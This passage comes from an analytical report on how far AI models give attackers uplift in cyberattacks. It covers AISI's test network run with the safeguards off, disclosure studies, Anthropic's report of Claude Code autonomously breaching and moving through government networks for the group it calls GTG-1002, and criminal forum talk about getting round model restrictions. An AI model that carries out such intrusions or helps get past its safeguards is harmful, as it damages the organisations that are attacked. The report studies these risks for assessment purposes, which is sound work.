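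Zero Energy partly answers this objection, because software on its machines tried to block malicious activity automatically. But no security team was investigating alerts or shutting the attacker out. AISI also had to turn off some of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

Not all of Zero Energy's differences from a real network favour the agent. It is small and has no cloud services, forgotten old machines or employees to deceive. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive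 Capabilities*.

The lack of a security team in the test is therefore a strong objection to applying these results to a bank, but a weak one for the small company. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra that started at six in the evening would finish by half past nine the next morning, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit into a weekend. If nobody at the company reads security alerts at night, an overnight attack would face no defenders, just as in the test.

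Whether agents can beat good defenders is still uncertain. Antani's decoys suggest that some agents are careless, if his company's figures are accurate. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent could beat one laboratory's security team and lose to another's, so anyone reporting such a result would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the model.

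### The safeguards were switched off

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy to find out the most that the models could do. The 12 successes therefore don't show how far an attacker would get with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refuse to help.

RAND's retest suggests that safeguards don't always prevent this kind of help, since publicly available models solved all of its challenges. However, those challenges used practice systems, and a developer may reasonably allow students and security staff to use a model on them. The retest therefore doesn't show that the same models would have helped as readily with an attack on a named business.

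Open-weight models weaken the objection further, because their users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned against using its finding to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But it now says that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. A criminal with the computing power to run such a model could then rent out access to novices.

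## What real attacks show about published knowledge and about AI

Records of real attacks can show what criminals do with an agent, which AISI's tests cannot, although the attacks are not experiments. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how attackers react when a flaw becomes public, so the record is longer for published knowledge than for AI.

### What happens after a flaw becomes public

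In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. They recorded attacks in nine separate weeks between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched them to 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. Some of these flaws became public only later, so the researchers could compare attacks on secret flaws with attacks on published ones.

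On average, publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret over the same period. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.4, and a regression on the same data gave only 0.11. When a vendor released a fix for a flaw that was already public, attacks fell by 0.48 a day in the first comparison but rose by 0.17 in the regression. A further analysis that accounted for the time since publication also found a fall. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few flaws could account for all of these figures.

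A fix can help attackers by giving them clues about the flaw. When a vendor published a flaw and its fix together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no fix.

Honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, instead searched records from 11 million real computers running Symantec's antivirus software. They were looking for zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before the public knows about it, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used this way between 2008 and 2011. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose, by a factor of around 100,000 in the most extreme case.

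Fifteen of the 18 zero-day flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. It looks as though a few groups had each exploit to themselves until disclosure, and then many others copied it. But attackers had already found all 18 flaws worth attacking, and working exploits were in circulation. Most flaws are not like that, so the enormous increase in attacks after disclosure can't be generalized to notices about ordinary flaws.

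It is also unclear whether disclosure increases the total number of attacks or only brings them forward. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. When finders told everyone at once, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

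Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study can't show how many attacks would have occurred if they had stayed secret. It did find that immediate disclosure had a larger effect in periods with more new flaws, perhaps because security staff had too many to deal with. If that still holds, announcing a flaw without warning the vendor was riskier than usual in October 2026, when the database gained 17,000 new entries.

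Attackers also react to published exploits. The security company Trustwave set up honeypots, or decoy systems, in six countries to imitate five business products. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, soon tried the published code on them. Exploit code often appears soon after a flaw is disclosed. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) reports a median delay of 12 days among serious flaws that attackers have used and for which public code exists.

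People are more likely to publish exploits for flaws that already interest attackers, so some of these attacks would have happened anyway. Still, these studies together are fairly good evidence that specific, usable information changes what attackers do, often within weeks.

### Why the results don't carry over to textbooks

None of these studies measures the harm done by general textbooks, and it would be a mistake to treat their numbers as an estimate of it. Researchers can count attacks on a flaw before and after its disclosure because the disclosure has a date and the attacks leave a recognisable trace. They can't do the same for a textbook, because its readers learn from it over years, may then use any of hundreds of methods, and leave no trace in attack logs of what they read.

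The studies also count attacks on a particular flaw, not attackers. If a criminal switches from another flaw to a newly published one, attacks on the new flaw rise but the number of criminals stays the same. The main concern with a textbook is whether it leads more people to attack or makes attackers more capable, and these studies were not designed to detect either effect.

The exploit studies could overstate or understate a textbook's effect. They could overstate it because a published exploit is immediately useful, even to someone who doesn't understand it, while most people who open a textbook will never attack anyone. But they could also understate it, because an exploit loses its value as victims install the fix, while what a reader learns from a good textbook may still be useful against software that hasn't been written yet.

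To measure the effect of textbooks, researchers could find a popular one that came out in different languages in different years, and check whether attacks by speakers of each language rose a few years after its release in that language. Growing interest in computing could produce the same pattern, however, because it also leads publishers to translate the book.

An AI agent can be useful to an attacker who doesn't understand it, just as a published exploit can. It also remains useful after the victim fixes one flaw, as a reader's education does, because the agent can look for another.

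### A spying campaign run through Claude

The best-known case of an AI agent in a real attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of misuse, says that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

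The attackers set the goals and built a system that connected Claude Code to existing open-source security tools. Claude then scanned dozens of internet-facing services, got in through a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It ran the commands itself, chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator, and changed its approach when it encountered unfamiliar systems. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download.

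Of the four stages in the NCSC's model, the agent did most of the survey and breach stages and a good part of the last. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case undermines the view that agents succeed only on test networks. Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could see what the attackers asked Claude to do. But it also sells the model and the safeguards, and others can't easily check its account because Guru and colleagues don't name the victims. Hughes and colleagues' warning about security firms that exaggerate small experiments applies to AI companies too.

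Readers can accept every fact in Anthropic's account and still disagree about what it shows about uplift. People who can build a system like this probably know how to break into a network by hand. The security tools already existed, and the attackers made the final decision about stealing the data themselves. On this reading, Claude saved skilled people a lot of work, which is throughput uplift. The case would be evidence of capability uplift only if the group could not have carried out the attack without Claude, and Anthropic's account does not establish that.

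It is even weaker evidence about novices. Guru and colleagues warn that low-skilled attackers will be able to build and run such systems, but that is a prediction. It depends largely on whether someone packages the system for others, as happened with earlier attack tools.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

GTG-1002 is only one attacker, but Guru and colleagues also looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

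Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or information. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. So GTG-1002 was far from typical, and most misuse looked more like programming help than a complete attack.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's ability to help and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic also observed attackers looking for user accounts on a victim's system 8.9% more often and developing capabilities 12% less often.

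Guru and colleagues present the rise in scores as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. But they chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, and they concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Better detection could explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier accounts misuse the model in each half of the year. If Anthropic documents 20% of both kinds in the first half, the riskier ones make up 100 of 300, or 33%. If it documents 50% of the riskier accounts in the second half, and still 20% of the low-risk ones, the riskier ones make up 250 of 450, or 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

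In the analysis, technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Guru and colleagues infer that the people who get the most uplift aren't necessarily the most skilled.

That claim goes further than the data. The score reflects what people asked for, how much the model could help and what harm might follow, but not what they could have done without the model. Claude also graded each user's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, so it could overrate a novice who copies an expert's prompts or underrate an expert who asks a lazy question. Such errors would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a great deal.

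### Attackers with little skill

Criminals' own discussions of AI are less dramatic. *Dark AI*, published in June 2026 by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground sites. Over 77% were about getting round the restrictions on public models. Another 22% were about uncensored models, which are free or cost up to $990 a month. Only about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack.

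The easy methods of getting around restrictions appealed to people with little skill, but BI.ZONE found that these methods mostly produced code with errors that would not run. Its staff also tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a finished tool. Experienced attackers could combine the working fragments, but novices were likely to get stuck. These findings resemble what Hughes and colleagues found on older forums, and the results of the trials in which assistants helped novices start an attack but rarely finish it.

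BI.ZONE sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, so its finding that novices still struggle goes somewhat against its commercial interest. But the evidence misses novices who get an agent to work, because they have no need to ask strangers for help.

BI.ZONE also concludes that the most advanced models can't yet carry out an attack autonomously. That was already too strong in June, because Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack by April. It may still have been true of the models ordinary criminals could get, the kind BI.ZONE tested. Those models should improve as open-weight models catch up, so this evidence will soon be out of date.

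### Why incident reports don't measure uplift

Each of these sources describes attackers who had AI, and nobody can see how the same people would have done without it. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use a model and 100 of them break into a company. The uplift is 1 percentage point if 90 would have succeeded without the model, but 9 points if only 10 would have. In both cases, the incident reports could describe the same 100 AI-assisted break-ins.

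A developer also sees only its own users. Anthropic can study what people ask Claude, but not what they do with a rival's product or with an open-weight model on their own computer. If it bans an attacker who then moves to another model, its records show that the misuse stopped, even if it continues elsewhere. The records also leave out the attackers who are best at avoiding detection, and those attackers may gain the most from AI.

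Publishers also choose which attacks to report, and a campaign against several governments makes a better report than a thousand failed attempts by teenagers. Readers therefore see the successes without knowing how many attempts there were. This selection can also hide successful attacks by AI agents, because a victim's logs may not show whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

Counts of AI-assisted attacks have a similar weakness. BI.ZONE says that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and then threefold in early 2026. But if criminals now use AI for routine work, as other people do, the share of attacks involving it will rise even if attacks become no more frequent or successful.

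Incident reports can still refute claims that something can't happen. For example, one well-documented case is enough to show that an AI agent can carry out most of a real intrusion. But incident reports can't show how many additional intrusions agents have caused, even if many such cases are documented.

### The phishing wave that didn't appear

If models were adding many attacks, the increase should eventually show up in overall figures. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for such an increase in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write fluent emails at almost no cost, so a naive forecaster would have predicted a large increase in phishing in 2023.

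The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing that year. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Attack numbers then seemed to stay stable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of writing emails was probably not what had limited attacks. The loss of free domain names seems to have affected phishing more than the arrival of free language models did.

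They admit that other explanations are possible. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the models. Fluent emails may also be less valuable than they look, since some scammers write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. Freenom's closure could also have hidden an increase due to AI, and counting attacks doesn't measure whether each one became more convincing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, say that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the consequences. Testing a model's abilities can identify the hazard, but it provides only part of what is needed to estimate how often attacks will occur. That also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, takes little skill to use or helps them avoid detection.

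Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested AI assistants with 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024 or earlier, answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the assistants sped up known techniques a little but didn't let complete novices carry out an attack from beginning to end.

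That judgement has held up fairly well for assistants. In RAND's later trial, hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with a chatbot, and observations of phishing in Anthropic's sample of banned accounts fell by 8.6% from the first half of the year to the second.

Much of the basis for Lukošiūtė and Swanda's moderate rating no longer holds for agents. In 2025, they said that agents often required custom software and "immense skill to build", and that adoption might spread if this stopped being an obstacle. By 2026, Sperisen and colleagues were solving RAND's challenges with an ordinary programming agent, and 80% of the users in Anthropic's sample had misused that same product. The paper's call to study adoption is still sound, but it would be misleading to cite its moderate rating as if it covered the agents of late 2026.

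### Attackers who exceed their known skill

A sudden move from simple attacks to difficult techniques by the same person or group would be better evidence of uplift than a list of incidents. If a forum member spent three years asking beginners' questions and then broke into a well-defended bank, an investigator would have reason to suspect help of some kind.

The attacker could have got help without a model by buying an exploit, hiring someone or joining a more capable group. The investigator may also have underestimated the attacker's skill, or wrongly attributed someone else's attack to them. Even the South Korean bank thief who reportedly asked an AI how to sell the data might have been a skilled hacker who had never sold stolen data before.

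Records of an attacker's work with a model would help show whether the model supplied skill the attacker lacked or saved time for someone already skilled. If the attacker repeatedly pasted in errors they didn't understand and the model solved them, the model was probably supplying the skill. If the attacker gave precise instructions and corrected the model's mistakes, it was probably saving them time. Developers hold many such records and could report how often each pattern occurs among the accounts they ban, which would be more informative than a risk score.

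### Shorter times from disclosure to attack

A model that turns a public notice into a working exploit should shorten the time between disclosure and the first attack. Published figures appear to show this. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before a fix was available.

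The average can be −7 days even if attackers exploit most flaws after the fix. If they exploit nine flaws 10 days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is (90 − 160) ÷ 10, or −7 days. So the average can fall because zero-day attacks become more common or last longer, even if nobody gets faster at turning notices into exploits.

The timing doesn't fit an explanation based on agents either. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that put the average at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. If that figure is comparable with Google's series, the average had already fallen by 58 of the 70 days before anyone had an agent that could run a serious attack.

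The recorded dates of attacks can also be misleading. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was when a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, not when an attack took place. An error in an earlier version of their data affected 40% of the exploitation dates by counting the publication of an exploit as an attack.

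This makes figures such as those in *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, hard to interpret. Rapid7 reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in a year. Either the attackers or the catalogue's maintainers may have become faster. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, recorded unsolicited traffic to about five million cloud addresses and in half of cases saw attacks more than 30 days before the flaw entered the catalogue. With delays that long, faster cataloguing could easily explain a drop of 3.5 days.

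A better test would use sightings of actual attacks, leave out zero-days, and separate flaws with a published exploit from those with only a notice. If models are writing exploits for attackers, the delay before attack should shrink most for flaws with only a notice, because attackers could already copy the published exploits for the others. Even then, the delay could have shrunk because attackers have other new tools or are sharing exploits privately.

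### When a model appears or disappears

The most promising evidence would come from natural experiments, in which an outside event gives one group access to a model but not another. Project Glasswing was one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, while its terms excluded Chinese and Russian firms. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms.

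Mosk found that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not change, even though each disclosure also gave attackers information and the older studies might suggest that attacks would increase. The share exploited within a month, which was 1.4% before the launch, fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

That fall could come entirely from the larger number of disclosures rather than from fewer attacks. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If companies disclose 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.56%, a 60% fall. The more telling result in this example is that 1,500 extra disclosures led to no extra exploited flaws.

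This doesn't contradict Bilge and Dumitras, who studied flaws that attackers were already using. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found may have been unknown to attackers until the company announced them, by which time a fix was often ready. A month is also a short time to wait, since only 42% of the exploits in Bilge and Dumitras's data appeared within 30 days of disclosure. However, Mosk found a similar fall over three months in a comparison with large firms outside China.

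Anthropic chose which companies got the model, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so something other than access may explain part of the difference. The bigger limitation for judging uplift is that attackers didn't get Mythos Preview, so the experiment shows how they responded when defenders had a better model, not what they would do with it.

The release of a powerful open-weight model would come closer to that test. Researchers could see whether attacks increased in the following weeks, particularly attacks that require something the new model does much better than older ones. But developers often release models at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one model. BI.ZONE saw a jump in underground discussion of getting round restrictions in December 2025 and January 2026, and attributed it to five major releases in the previous weeks, but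 nobody could tell from that which model mattered. The publicity about GTG-1002 in November might also have made criminals curious, and more discussion may not have led to more attacks.

Withdrawing or restricting a model would allow the opposite test. When Freenom closed, phishing dropped suddenly, which is good evidence that criminals had depended on it and had no equally convenient replacement. If a developer cut off a model and attacks didn't fall, attackers would most likely have switched to another model, so the result would not apply to models as a whole. A fall would also be ambiguous if the developer had acted because of a wave of misuse, since such waves often subside on their own. The clearest evidence would come from a model that became unavailable for an unrelated reason, such as a commercial dispute or a long technical failure, while its users had no close substitute.

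## From uplift to expected harm, with defenders counted

Uplift for one attacker is not yet a risk to society. A model that doubles a novice's chance of breaking into the small company does almost no harm if only a handful of people ever try. Expected harm is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented.

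| | Before the assistant | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 12,000 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 1.5% | × 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $10.8 million | × 2.7 |

Success per attempt rises by a factor of 1.5, but harm rises by a factor of 2.7. Even a perfect trial would measure only the change in success, which alone would bring expected harm to $6 million. The other $4.8 million comes from extra attackers and extra attempts. A trial can't measure those because the researchers decide how many people take part and how often they try.

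*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same comparison separately for each route to harm, then adds up the differences. Averaging across all attackers can hide a rise in successful attacks. Suppose that 10,000 novices who succeed 0.4% of the time join the original 10,000 attackers, and everyone makes two attempts. The average success rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 200 to 280.

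Better defence can bring the total back down, but it has to offset the extra attempts as well as the uplift. If defenders only got the chance of success back to 1%, harm would still be $7.2 million. If the harm per success stayed the same, the chance would have to fall to about 0.56% to return the total to $4 million, which is 4,000,000 ÷ (36,000 × 20,000). Defenders could also limit the damage from each break-in, for example by keeping good backups. Cutting the chance of success to 0.75% and the harm per success to about $14,800 would also bring the total to $4 million.

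Real losses can be far larger than $20,000. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. At $3 million per success, losses in the example rise from $600 million before the assistant to $1.62 billion with it. The ratio is still 2.7, but the case for spending on prevention is much stronger.

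The largest 10% of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. As a rough illustration, if nine breaches cost $3 million each and one costs $28 million, that one accounts for about half of the total. A model that doubled the number of $28 million breaches, and did nothing else, would increase successful attacks by 10% but harm by 51%.

### Which parts of an attack get cheaper

A language model could lead to more attempted attacks by making each attempt cheaper, even if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success. Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000 and 1% of attempts succeed, so an attempt brings in $100 on average. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt from $150 to $80, the average attempt goes from losing $50 to making $20, which could attract new attackers.

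Rodriguez and colleagues consider falling costs the main danger from advanced AI in cybersecurity, because expense has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. To find which stages of an attack cost the most, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to price 13 very damaging attacks, stage by stage. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each attack without AI, along with any direct expenses. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

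| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Preparing the malicious code or files | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivering them | 8.3% | 4 |
| Using the flaw | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Controlling it from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
| Doing what the attacker came to do | 17.6% | 5 |

If a model made the preparation free and changed nothing else, an attack would cost about 36% less, so a group with a fixed budget could afford 1.56 times as many attacks. Making the installation free would reduce the cost by only 3%.

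These shares are rough. Leaving out one attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, cuts the last stage's share from 17.6% to 11%. All 13 attacks were on the scale of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, or the WannaCry ransomware, so the costs of breaking into a small company may be divided quite differently. The experts also based their estimates on the cost of a specialist's time. A novice might be unable to do some of the work at all, in which case a model would change what they can do as well as what it costs.

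Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, an old Google model, on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers connect avoiding detection mainly with installing and controlling a foothold, which together make up less than 10% of the cost. So the model did best on the tasks where it could reduce the cost least, although its skill with malware was relevant to the most expensive stage.

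They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, rather than giving them new abilities. That conclusion is out of date, given how much of an attack agents can complete in late 2026. The cost shares are less dated because they describe attacks without AI. But the test only showed whether the model could solve a challenge, and didn't measure how many days of work or how much money this would save an attacker.

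### Nine models of risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, tries to estimate every quantity in the formula. It covers nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the team used police, government, media and industry sources to estimate what the four quantities would be without AI, and an outside expert reviewed the estimates.

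To estimate how AI would change each quantity, the team then used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked experts questions such as "If attackers had an AI that could solve everything up to this task, how likely would they be to succeed at this step of the attack?"

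Nine of the 43 security experts approached gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. A full set was 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. A computer combined the results by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

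Human experts were too scarce and expensive to use for all nine scenarios, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds for eight of them. The team compared the model with the human experts on the ninth, a ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. The comparison can't show whose estimates were right, but if the human experts' were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

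With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts expected AI tools of that time to hinder skilled attackers. They also point to a statistical cause, which is that estimators can leave out rare, expensive outcomes. If nine outcomes in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $21 million, the average is $3 million, but an estimator who gives a narrow range around the usual outcome will report $1 million. Harm then seems to fall although nothing has changed. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made anyone safer.

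No single quantity accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues calculated each quantity's share using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By their method, success per attempt accounts for ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.7, or about 41%, of the increase in the invented example at the start of this section. Attempts per attacker account for another 41%, and the number of attackers accounts for 18%.

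The estimates are very uncertain, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, and their disagreement about these grew as the AI became more capable.

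Two assumptions probably push the estimates up: attackers can use the AI as if it had no safeguards, and defenders don't respond to the new threat. The method also can't estimate the risk of attacks that novices have never attempted. If no script kiddie has ever attacked a nuclear plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. This is a serious gap for anyone mainly worried that AI will let new attackers attempt new kinds of attacks.

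An alternative is to ask experts about harm directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this kind of modelling, suspects that experts would do better if someone described a model's abilities and asked them for the expected annual damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to this. It surveyed experts about worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the AI capability in question was widely available. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

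GovAI's sample was also small, and its experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. Direct questions are easier to answer, but when two experts give very different totals, it is hard to see why. With the nine models, readers can at least see whether experts disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success.

### The older case for publishing

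These estimates include little or no benefit from defenders using the same knowledge, though that benefit is the main reason security researchers publish it. Cryptographers had doubts about relying on secrecy by the late nineteenth century, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). A flaw exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it, and describing the attack gives defenders a chance to fix the flaw. But few researchers now favour publishing everything at once. They generally prefer to disclose in stages so that the vendor can act first, and they expect a good paper about an attack to suggest a remedy.

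The law professor Swire (2004) began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* with two conflicting slogans: "there is no security through obscurity," from programmers, and "loose lips sink ships," from the Second World War. He argued that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
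|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A general textbook probably belongs in the top row, and in the right-hand column if many of its readers go on to defend systems. Details of a flaw that nobody has fixed belong in the bottom row. They help attackers, but the people who write the fix also need them.

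Swire's earlier draft from 2001, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why secrecy often works worse for computers than for armies. He compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk round it. Attackers can easily probe widely sold software many times and tell one another what they find, so its maker should assume that they will learn how it works.

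The case for openness assumes that disclosure hardly helps attackers, that it leads to better defences, and that those defences spread to other people. Swire thought that one or more of these assumptions often failed in practice. He also suggested that supporters of openness assumed outsiders already knew everything relevant. Shostack + Friends, a security blog, disputes this. It distinguishes public, restricted and underground markets for information, and suggests that supporters need only claim that attackers already know enough. That claim is easier to defend, but "enough" depends on the attacker. A public description of a flaw may be enough for an expert but useless to a novice until a model turns it into a working exploit.

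### Whether it carries over to models

Publishing a flaw gives everyone the same warning. When an attacker uses a model to find a flaw, only the attacker sees the answer, and the system's owner learns of the flaw only by running a similar search or being attacked. Releasing a model therefore lets defenders search for flaws themselves, but it doesn't give them the warning that made disclosure useful to them.

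Swire found that openness benefits defenders most when there are many of them and no practical way to reach them without also reaching attackers. A textbook publisher is in that position, since a bookshop can't sell only to people with good intentions. The developer of a closed model can partly separate defenders from attackers, because it can check who its customers are. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a plan to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities than other users get. Swire's reasoning therefore supports unrestricted access more strongly for textbooks than for closed models. A developer that has published a model's weights is in much the same position as the textbook publisher.

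Agents also strengthen Swire's point about the pit by making repeated probing easier, so a company gains even less by hiding how its systems work. But he noted that defenders can keep filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that every attack is like a first attack. Antani's decoys work on this principle.

Early access for defenders matters because harm that occurs while they catch up can take years to offset. In the invented example, suppose attackers get the assistant first and harm is $10.8 million for a year. Defenders then use it so well that harm falls to $3 million a year, which is $1 million below the original level. It would take almost seven more years to offset the extra harm from the first year. If defenders had gone first, that extra harm might never have occurred. The head start can't last long, though, if open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones.

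Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gathered nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, defenders design their own networks and can watch them, but attackers choose whom to attack and when. He concluded that AI would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, with no single answer overall. Defenders also don't all benefit equally, because large organisations can pay for skilled teams that work around the clock and small ones can't.

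Because of this inequality, total harm can rise even if defenses improve on average. Suppose that AI lets large companies cut an attacker's chance of success to 0.3%, while the chance stays at 1.5% for small ones. With the 36,000 attempts in the example, total harm is below the original $4 million if fewer than about 21% of them target small companies. If attackers respond by aiming half of their attempts at small companies, harm rises to about $6.5 million. It might be lower than that, since small companies usually have less to steal.

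### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mosk's study provides the best evidence from 2026 that defenders have gained. In it, companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, but attackers did not exploit more of them. OpenAI's quick repair after the Hacktron researchers' report is a smaller example.

OpenAI has also built an agent called Aardvark, which searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. By December 2025 it had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI didn't say how many of them the maintainers had fixed, and it has an interest in showing that its models help defenders.

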